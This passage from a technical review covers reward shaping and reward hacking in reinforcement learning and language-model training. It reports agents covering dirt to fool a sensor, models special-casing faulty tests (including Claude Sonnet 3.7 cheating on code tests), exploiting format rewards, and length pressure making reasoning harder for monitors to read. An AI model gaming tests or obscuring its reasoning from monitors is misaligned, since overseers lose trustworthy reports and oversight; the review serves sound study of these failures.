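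Covering dirt or picking it up raises the sensor count by 1, and delivering it adds nothing more. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that covered the dirt and one that delivered it. Their final sensor counts were almost the same (24.0 and 23.9), but the first delivered no dirt and the second delivered 3.6 units on average.

An agent that trained for 500 episodes on the change in the sensor count, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt, covered two cells and delivered nothing. Its sensor count was 23. (Some of the bookkeeping for this agent is off. The count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 means that three cells had stopped looking dirty, but Osei's accounts list only two.)

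Osei then added a penalty of 2.0 for each covering, and for ending the episode with an undelivered unit. These are the only two ways to raise the sensor count without a delivery, so

sensor gain = deliveries + number of penalised events.

This makes it easy to compare behaviours under the new reward, leaving out shaping and discounting.

| Behaviour | Sensor gain | Deliveries | Penalised events | Combined reward |
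|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver all four units | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Deliver two, leave the rest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover all four cells | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| What the trained agent did | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty made honest cleaning the best behaviour, but the agent still had to discover it. Random exploration soon finds how to cover dirt because that takes one action, whereas delivery takes a long chain of actions. Osei therefore recorded 20 episodes of the hand-written honest policy and filled half of every training batch with them.

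In an earlier version, these demonstrations shared a memory of 10,000 steps, or 250 episodes, with the agent's own experience. Once the memory was full, new experience began to overwrite the demonstrations. The number of deliveries then fell back towards the level of the agent without a penalty, even though the reward had not changed and honest cleaning was still the best policy under it. Osei solved the problem by storing the demonstrations separately, where nothing could overwrite them.

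With protected demonstrations and 800 episodes of training, the agent delivered two of the four units, covered nothing and incurred one penalised event. It must therefore have ended the episode holding a unit that it never delivered. Osei's figures thus contradict the claims that the penalty "eliminates the gaming behavior from the final policy" (abstract) and that the agent no longer abandons dirt (discussion). The agent would have raised its combined reward from 1 to 2 by leaving the undelivered unit on the floor.

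Osei attributes the missing deliveries to incomplete training, because the agent still moved back and forth near the edges of the grid. The discount factor of 0.95 may also have weakened the penalty. Picking up dirt earns 1 at once, but the penalty of 2 comes only on the last step. If that step is at least 14 steps away, the discounted penalty is below 1, so picking up a unit and never delivering it is better than leaving it alone. The agent also can't predict when the penalty will come, because its input includes only the grid, its position and whether it is carrying dirt, not the time left.

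The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the second agent also had demonstrations and 300 more episodes. The relapse suggests that the penalty alone was not enough. Osei trained and tested both agents on a single fixed layout and makes no claim about others. Osei also proposes a hard limit, where training code would stop the agent after K penalised events so that deliveries could never fall more than K below the sensor gain. Osei did not test this limit, and an agent that does nothing also satisfies it.

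### Does the policy pursue the reward?

In the cases so far, the agent misses the best behaviour on the tasks it trained on. It can also score well on those tasks but behave differently when conditions change, if it learned something slightly different from what the reward described.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward adjusts a network during training so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. The network need not represent reward at all, let alone pursue it. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no reason to press it, because its training has not strengthened thoughts about buttons.

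Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but most people don't pursue that as their main aim.

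Turner later restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. He also corrected the claim that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, which is not always true.

The main reply is that reward-seeking may still be common, even though it doesn't follow by definition. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later added that he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model that cheated on the automated tests for its code. Another commenter distinguished the aim of the training process, which does search for high-reward policies, from the aim of the resulting policy.

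Both sides can be right, because the argument shows only that training isn't guaranteed to produce agents that seek reward, not how often it does. Turner's further claim that reward-seeking was never a likely problem for such agents needs separate evidence. For a designer, the argument means that a robot that takes route B in training may have learned to keep to open space, to turn left at the start or to seek the bonus, since all three earn the same reward on the training map.

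### The same reward, different habits

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn when several goals fit the reward equally well. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

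In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills but applies them to the wrong goal, even though the reward was correct throughout training. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and where they were plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all, even those it didn't need.

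Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent has one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates the return from each state. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate fell once the agent had passed.

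A little variety in training can help a lot. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and that agent went on to find coins anywhere. But variety helps only if it separates the right goal from the wrong one. The original training levels already differed in many other ways, and the agent still made the error. A designer who wants the robot to keep to the centre should therefore vary where the centre lies.

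The result also depends on the learning algorithm. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports that an algorithm called ACE learned to pursue the coin even though the coin was always on the right in training. But ACE kept learning in the test levels, without any reward, so the comparison with the standard agent is not quite even.

A language-model experiment also holds the approved answers fixed. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and a co-author (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. The model could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. When they added an instruction that encouraged this, the model hacked 28% of the time. They then discarded every hack, checked the remaining answers by program and by hand, and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest ones.

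The model hacked less after training on honest answers that kept the encouraging instruction, as one would expect. When the instruction was removed from the same answers, the model hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind. The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this increase. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction, the model probably learned to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

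The result depends on the model. GPT-4o also hacked more after this training, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, did so less. Removing the instruction still led to more hacking than keeping it in every model tested. Azarbal and the co-author used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples, so the experiment supports Turner's view of reward only by analogy. As a commenter noted, the experiment shows that the reasoning a model writes down affects what it learns, while Turner's claim concerns the computations inside the model. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help separate the two, but the post doesn't include that test.

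Azarbal has since described how to use the effect in the opposite direction. The model first answers under an instruction that discourages bad behaviour. Training then reinforces those answers as if the model had given them under a more permissive instruction, so that it learns to behave well even when its instructions allow bad behaviour.

### What happens when the term goes away?

Suppose the designer removes the bonus for route B once the robot has learned that route. If training stops too, the robot keeps taking route B. If training continues on the task reward alone, route A is again better by 2, and the robot will switch if it explores enough to find this out. Otherwise it may stay on route B, just as too little exploration might earlier have kept it on route A.

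Experiments in which a term fades or loses its influence are consistent with this. Yokoyama and colleagues trained robots that kept reaching their goals after the distance reward had faded to zero, but the remaining reward also favoured reaching the goal. With policy invariant explicit shaping, agents that began with misleading advice returned to the optimal policy as the advice faded.

Gupta and colleagues' CartPole test is closer to the removal of a reward term. Their agent first trained on the plain sum of the task reward and a bonus for bad actions during a warm-up period. An agent that kept this reward throughout scored 9. Once the two-level method began to adjust the weights, the agent recovered quickly and ended at about 475, so the behaviour that the bonus encouraged didn't last. But that behaviour was easy to abandon because it lost the agent nearly all of its task return, and the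 method can turn a bonus into a penalty rather than just fade it out.

Neither test used a style with a small return gap, such as route B, where the task reward would push the policy back much less strongly. A commenter raised the same question about the language model that learned to hack from honest answers, asking whether its hacking would persist under ordinary reinforcement learning that continued to filter out hacks. The post reports no such test.

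## Do added terms steer language models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. The episode ends when the answer does. The reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that checks the answer or from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Nearly all such training uses a discount factor of 1.

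Unlike on the grid, the designer does not need a reward machine to supply memory. The state already contains the whole text, so a reward can depend on anything in the answer. The designer can also multiply a task score by a style score, because there is only one reward to give.

Yang and colleagues list the usual added terms: length, format, style, grammar and readability, and progress at individual steps. They group these under reward shaping, which they define as leaving the optimal policy roughly unchanged. A penalty for long answers doesn't fit that definition if long answers are more often correct, because the designer is then trying to make the model give up task return, as in route B.

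A language model can also collect a bonus by repeating itself, like the robot that steps back and forth between central cells. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and earns a bonus for writing special tokens meant to support its visual reasoning. A separate penalty discourages it from repeating them. Without that penalty, the model wrote up to 18.7 of these tokens per answer, and its average score on a visual benchmark fell from 51.3 to 47.0.

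### The penalty for leaving the reference model

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model to reason with an algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The algorithm turns each answer's reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Training also subtracts a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often an earlier copy of itself. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let ρ be the reference model's probability of an answer divided by the current model's. DeepSeek-AI estimates the penalty for that answer as

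β(ρ − log ρ − 1),

where β is the weight. The bracket is zero when the two models agree. If the current model has made the answer ten times as likely, ρ is 0.1 and the bracket is about 1.4.

The KL penalty changes what an added term can do. If the rewards and the reference model stay fixed, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(r/β).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one gets 0.1 more reward for its style. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes that answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.001, it does so practically always. When the KL penalty is substantial, raising an added term's weight shifts the best policy gradually, whereas in the earlier examples it changed nothing until the best policy suddenly switched.

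DeepSeek-AI used β = 0.001, but the calculation above applies only loosely because GRPO rescales the rewards. During the 10,400-step run for their first reasoning model, they replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it could change overall. Some teams omit the penalty, including the one behind the medical search agent discussed below.

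### Keeping the reasoning in one language

That first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a language-consistency reward:

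words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

They added this directly to the rest of the reward, so a one-point rise in the percentage of words in the target language is worth as much as a one-point rise in accuracy. Suppose the model solves 70% of a set of problems when 90% of its words are in the target language. Leaving out the format reward, its average reward is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. If it used only the target language, it would earn 1 plus its accuracy, so its reward would be higher as long as its accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points and stayed above 60%.

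The actual loss in performance seems to have been much smaller. DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Language consistency fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward had comparable results in mathematics and slightly worse results in coding. DeepSeek-AI accepted this loss because people prefer readable reasoning. The comparison covers one small model and shows its results only as curves, so it is better evidence that the reward worked than of how much performance a large model would lose.

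The full-size model's results can't show how much the language reward lowers performance either. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports AIME scores of 59.0% after fine-tuning on a small set of readable examples, 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the language reward, and 79.8% for the finished model. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, however, the finished model scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute that gap to the language reward.

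Guo and colleagues still list language mixing as a limitation. When someone asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese, the model may reason and answer in English. Guo and colleagues suggest that the underlying model gets better results in English and Chinese because it mostly trained on them. If so, the return gap is larger for other languages, and a reward that works for Chinese may be too weak for those languages.

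A designer can make the language term much stricter by multiplying. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) uses

reward = language score × format check × (½ task score + ½ average of other terms).

The format check is 0 or 1, and the language score lies between 0 and 1. A correct answer in the wrong language can therefore earn nothing, whereas under DeepSeek-AI's sum it would still earn the full reward for correctness. The format check also rejects placeholder reasoning such as "none" or "no reasoning", because an earlier version of the model produced it. However, a model that rarely meets such a strict rule gets little reward to learn from.

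### Paying for format only when the answer is correct

In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese by searching the web, often over dozens of steps. A search can run so long that the text exceeds the model's context window, the maximum amount it can process at once, and the agent fails to finish.

The team first used the sum of a correctness score and a format score as the reward. The format score rose throughout training, while the correctness score went up and down with no clear trend. The agent had learned to force out an answer before the window filled up, because a well-formed answer earned some reward even if it was wrong.

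They then paid for format only when the answer was correct:

- correct and well formatted: 1.0
- correct but badly formatted: 0.8
- wrong: 0

This is gating, because correctness opens or closes the gate for the other reward. With the gated reward, both scores rose together.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the agent can either search thoroughly or answer early, all its correct answers are well formatted, and the format reward in the sum is 0.2.

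| | Search thoroughly | Answer early |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formatted answers | 40% | 100% |
| Correct answers | 30% | 20% |
| Average reward, format added | 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Average reward, format gated | 0.30 | 0.20 |

When the rewards are added, answering early earns a higher total whenever the format reward is above (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17. This is the same lower limit as in the two-route example, but here the term makes a behaviour that nobody wanted score highest.

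Lowering the format reward to 0.1 would fix the example, but may not fix the training. Lin and colleagues also used GRPO, with eight attempts per question. If all eight answers are wrong and three are well formatted, those three get an advantage of about +1.3 and the other five about −0.8. These advantages are the same whether the format reward is 0.2 or 0.002, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. On the hardest questions, the agent therefore learns only about format, and a smaller format reward doesn't weaken the effect. With gating, all eight answers get a reward of 0 and the question has no effect. Lin and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it fits their remark that the model exploited the format reward even when it was a small fraction of the total.

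The gate ensures that wrong answers get no reward, but the reward can still favour losing up to a fifth of the correct answers for the sake of format. An agent that is right 25% of the time and always formats its answer gets an average reward of 0.25, while one that is right 30% of the time and never formats its answer gets 0.24.

The evidence for gating here is a comparison of training curves for one model. Lin and colleagues don't report final test scores for the agent trained on the summed reward. They do report that the gated agent, which earned nothing for merely finishing a search, went from finishing 67.6% of its searches before reinforcement learning to 72.5% after, on a Chinese web-search benchmark.

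### What a gate leaves open

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, offers a general rule:

R = goal reward + g × (sum of the other terms),

where the gate g is near zero for a wrong answer and opens for a right one. For a search agent, the goal reward is F1, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer matches the correct one, and the gate is F1 × sigmoid(F1). (The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0.5 at zero to 0.73 at one.) The other terms cover matters such as the cost of the search and whether sources support the answer.

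The text's claim that improving these terms "can't come at the expense of correctness" is true when an answer earns either full marks or none, but not when it can earn partial marks. For example, an answer with an F1 of 0.8 whose other terms add up to 1 earns 0.8 + 0.55 = 1.35, while a perfect answer whose other terms add up to 0.4 earns only 1 + 0.29 = 1.29.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, found another weakness, which appears when every answer is correct. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. In each task, the main score gated a reward for short answers. For comparison, they also trained the model without any of the gated terms. This version scored 7.9 points higher on mathematics and also higher on code, but 5.3 points lower on writing, where one of the removed terms was a quality score from another model.

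The training method standardises each reward separately within a group of answers, then adds the results. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct and one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest. The correctness rewards are identical, but standardising the length scores magnifies the tiny difference, so that answer gets −2.47. In a group with four correct answers that have full length scores and four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets −1.87. Training therefore pushes the model away from a slightly long correct answer harder than from a wrong one. Towards the end of training, about 16% of the mathematics groups consisted entirely of correct answers.

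CONCUR changes the standardised scores of each gated term just enough that no answer with a lower main score ranks above one with a higher main score. By default, it also gives equal scores to all answers that reach the maximum. Leng and colleagues report that it beat seven existing methods on average across three models, and also beat dropping the gated terms.

CONCUR protects the task from the preference for short answers by removing most of that preference, which is a drawback for a designer who wants them. In mathematics an answer is either right or wrong, so every correct answer reaches the maximum and gets the same length score, however long it is. The length reward then only widens the gap between right and wrong answers. Other methods that Leng and colleagues mention instead use the extra reward only to rank the correct answers, which suits this designer better.

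### How much accuracy does a shorter answer cost?

Many language models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which takes time and money. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer as its accuracy rose, although its training did not reward length. A designer who wants shorter reasoning from such a model would expect to give up some accuracy.

Longer outputs are not always better. Lin and colleagues' search agent wrote less as training went on, while its reward went up. In *ATLAS*, removing the length penalty made answers 43.8% longer and slightly worse. The return gap between short and long outputs depends on the task and on how much of the longer text is useful.

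*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model used about 2,100 tokens per problem and scored 60.4% on a test of difficult decisions. A penalty for reasoning beyond 512 tokens roughly halved the length and lowered the score to 52.9%. The model still used about twice the budget, so it often exceeded the limit despite the penalty. For the released models, the developers chose a budget of 3,072 tokens to limit the drop in score on problems that need longer calculations.

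*ExpThink* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different values of r_pen, the reward for a correct but overlong answer. A lower r_pen means a stricter penalty. At 0.5, the model scored 82.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 28.8% on AIME. At 0.7, scores on most benchmarks were 2 to 7 percentage points higher, but answers were over 50% longer. At 0, the MATH-500 and AIME scores fell to 43.6% and 7.92%, far below those of the original model.

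A simple inequality accounts for this pattern. Suppose a short correct answer earns 1, and the model is right with probability p_short if it keeps its answer short and p_long if it doesn't. Writing a short answer is better when

p_short > r_pen × p_long.

With r_pen = 0.7, the model should shorten its answer only if it keeps at least 70% of its accuracy, and with r_pen = 0.5, only if it keeps at least half. With r_pen = 0, a long correct answer is worth no more than a wrong one, so any chance of a short correct answer is better. The collapse therefore results from the reward itself, and better training would not have prevented it.

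The strength of the penalty mattered similarly in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026). At a strength of 1.0, answers became much shorter but the model hardly improved at its tasks. As the strength fell, answers grew longer and performance rose, then levelled off. The authors still had to find an acceptable trade-off between length and performance, and chose a strength of 0.33, near the point where performance stopped rising.

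Where the penalty falls matters too. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a penalty on the whole answer with penalties on its separate steps. The whole-answer penalty cut length by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%, probably because the model removed necessary steps along with redundant ones. A fixed penalty on every step seriously hurt performance on AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with an average of 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which penalises some steps more than others, reached the same accuracy with 3,486.

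These penalties can also go wrong by rewarding brevity for its own sake. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates search queries for users, points out that reasoning may be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without reading the input. A plain length penalty treats both cases the same way. When the pressure to shorten continued without a check on quality, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to produce good queries without it. Rewarding an exact length is no better, since the model can pad its reasoning with repetition.

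A discount factor slightly below 1 would avoid part of this problem. Yang and colleagues point out that it makes the final reward smaller for longer answers. With γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer shrinks to about 0.61 after 5,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 still gets 0 at any length, so the penalty automatically applies only to correct answers. The survey describes the idea as largely unexplored for language models.

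All these comparisons assume that the task score measures what the designer wants. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions, with and without a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The reference answers averaged 97 tokens.

| Model | Length reward | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 43.5 | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 54.4 | 130 |
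| Qwen3-8B | yes | 48.6 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 67.0 | 149 |

The length reward lowered the scores a lot, but the authors don't see this as a large loss. They call the longer answers "verbosity hacking", meaning that the models had learned to raise their scores by adding text. If they are right, the length reward corrected an error in the task reward, a problem the next section discusses. We can't tell from the table how much of the larger model's 18-point difference came from padding and how much from useful detail, but human readers could judge this by comparing the two sets of instructions.

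### When a reward changes what the reasoning reveals

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer and look for unwanted behaviour. A reward on that text could make it less informative. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (March 2026), Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to predict when this will happen.

They divide the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final answer, such as whether code passes its tests. The reasoning reward depends only on the text the model writes beforehand. The output reward acts on the computation that leads to the answer, while the reasoning reward acts on the words. The relation between the two parts falls into one of three classes:

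- **Aligned:** text that earns a high reasoning reward requires the model to do computation that also improves its output. A reward for logically sound steps is an example.
- **Orthogonal:** some text both earns a high reasoning reward and accurately describes the computation that the output needs. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, because the model can explain anything in capitals.
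- **In conflict:** text that earns a high reasoning reward can't describe the computation that the output needs.

The framework predicts that a model's reasoning will become harder to monitor only when the rewards conflict. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can change that text without changing the model's behaviour.

A coin-flip task shows how an ordinary length penalty can create a conflict. The model reads a sequence of flips and must give the final state. To answer correctly, it has to track the flips in its reasoning, but the length penalty leaves too little room to do this in plain words. The trained model used abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was tracking.

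Kaufmann and colleagues trained models on several pairs of rewards, in this task and in one about code with hidden backdoors. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. Monitoring became much less effective under the pairs they had classed as conflicting, and stayed effective under the others. Conflicting pairs were also much harder to optimise. Models tend to reason openly by default, and only strong training pressure overcame this. That may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of transparency even though the reward favoured one.

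A conflict in this sense is different from a return gap. DeepSeek-AI's language reward appears to have reduced coding performance somewhat, so it probably created a small return gap. But a model can describe its computation accurately in a single language, so the reward would count as orthogonal under the framework.

The framework's predictions assume that the model's reasoning is transparent before training and that the model does the essential computation in the text. To classify a pair of rewards, the designer has to know what computation the task requires, which is easy for coin flips and much harder for open-ended work. The classes predict the direction of the effect, but not its size or how much training it takes. The same kind of reward can also fall into different classes on different tasks. For example, a length penalty conflicts with a task that needs a long written calculation,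 but not with one that can be explained in a sentence.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, later applied the labels to directions inside models that score answers. Two reward terms are called aligned if the cosine of the angle between their directions is above 0.5, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. This measures whether the terms respond to similar features. It involves no training on the combined reward, so it doesn't test the predictions above and can't show whether a model's reasoning became harder to read.

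Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give more relevant evidence on length. They trained three models on mathematics problems with three kinds of length pressure:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts off every answer at a fixed limit and rewards it only if what remains is correct. An answer already under the limit feels no further pressure.
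- **L1** states a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction. The user can choose the target after training, much as a player can choose a style for Sony's coachable agents.
- **GLP** compares answers to the same problem. The shortest gets a length score of 0.5 and the longest −0.5, but a wrong answer can only lose by its length, never gain.

The researchers then measured faithfulness, defined as how much the reasoning helps another model predict answers to similar questions. For example, if the predictor is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 74% with it, the reasoning has added 14 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the score is 35%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but not always in those where the reasoning had shrunk most.

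| Model and method | Reasoning shortened by | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and that of Olmo3-7B by 29% without reducing faithfulness.

Most of the losses came from models becoming less consistent, not from information missing from the text. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as the reason. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose, but it also predicted diabetes in about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal levels. Its faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues' classes don't cover failures where the text stays readable but the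 answers stop following it.

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models hints, such as a user's political views or a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis, and tested whether a reader could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. The trained models acknowledged the hints' influence about as often as the originals, except after very heavy compression. This is compatible with the framework, since a model can acknowledge an influence in one sentence. The evidence is indirect, because the length pressure was applied to mathematics problems without such hints. Where monitorability did fall, the loss depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its final length. A token limit that is harmless for one model may therefore make another much harder to monitor.

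## Does the preferred behaviour survive stronger optimisation?

A preferred behaviour can look secure throughout a short training run but fail under stronger optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training searches for higher reward. This pressure goes up when a designer trains for longer, uses a larger network or relaxes the limits on how far the policy may change. Similarly, pressure to shorten the reasoning did little harm to monitorability until that pressure became very strong.

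Whether the behaviour survives should depend on why the agent adopted it. If it earns the most combined reward, further training should make it more reliable. But the agent may have adopted it because training was short, because it had not yet tried the alternatives, or because the behaviour was an easy way to earn the added reward. In those cases, further training should replace it with whatever earns more combined reward.

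Suppose the robot in the two-route example currently takes route B, earns a bonus for each central cell and has a limit of 20 steps.

| Bonus per cell | Return from route B | Best alternative | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6 | Route A, 4 | Takes route A |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | Route B with two extra central steps, 4.8 | Stays on route B |
| 2 | 10 | Loitering in the centre until the last moment, 22 | Loiters |

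If training stopped at this point, the designer would see the same behaviour in all three cases. Microsoft's wall-avoiding agent may likewise have kept off the walls only because its training ended early.

In practice, a lead of 0.4, as in the middle row, may be too small for a noisy learner to detect. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those a particular optimiser finds. Longer training affects only what the optimiser finds, while a larger network also adds policies that the method can represent. Each new policy competes with route B and sets a lower or upper limit on the weight, so a larger network can only narrow the range of weights that work unless it also finds a better version of route B.

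### When can a reward be hacked?

Suppose we could write down everything the designer wants as a single "true reward". The combined reward, on which the agent actually trains, is then a proxy for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition doesn't depend on which policy is best or whether training would ever make that switch.

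Unhackability is a very strict condition. Suppose the designer prefers route B because each wall cell does damage worth 1, so the true returns are −1 for route A and 1 for route B. With a bonus of 0.8, route B also has the higher proxy return. But a robot that takes route B with four extra steps in the centre has a proxy return of 4.4, compared with 4 for route A, and a true return of −3, compared with −1. Switching from route A to this longer version of route B would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Further training would then remove the extra steps.

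Skalse and colleagues prove that when we consider all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically.

For example, suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on which policies are best and worst, and both are rescaled so that the worst policy returns 0 and the best returns 1. Suppose also that a third policy returns 0.6 under the true reward and 0.4 under the proxy. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best and worst policies returns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Switching from the third policy to the coin toss raises the proxy return from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.5. This kind of conflict is impossible only if every policy has the same rescaled return under both rewards, in which case the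 two rewards rank all policies the same way.

This agent has to remember its coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues reach the same result for policies without memory, because expected return is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The result also holds if we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, every reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out if the omitted things together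 are worth no more than any single thing it includes.

Even the good proxy fails when policies can be stochastic. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, while one that cleans the attic half of the time scores 0.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Most of the algorithms in earlier sections train stochastic policies, so the stricter result usually applies.

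Potential-based shaping passes the strict test because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. An added term that makes route B best must fail the test against the task reward, because it is meant to change the ranking of policies. The designer should instead compare the combined reward with everything they want, though that pair will almost always be hackable too. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether the agent switches to a policy that raises the combined reward but is worse by the designer's full criteria depends on the path training takes.

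### Why a good behaviour can appear and then vanish

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains geometrically how this happens during training.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. A reward therefore acts as a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the return depends on how far the policy lies in that direction. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Roughly, training moves the occupancy measure in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face, then along that face.

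A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose an agent can collect any amounts x and y of two things, as long as x + 2y ≤ 10. The designer wants only y, but the agent is trained with x + y as its reward.

| Stage of training | x | y (true reward) | x + y (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reaches the limit | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the agent can increase both amounts. Once it reaches the limit, giving up one unit of y makes room for two units of x, so the proxy continues to rise while the true reward falls to zero. The designer may like the agent's behaviour partway through optimisation, but that behaviour did not maximise the proxy. The balanced policy from an earlier example, which no fixed weight could select, might also appear briefly during optimisation.

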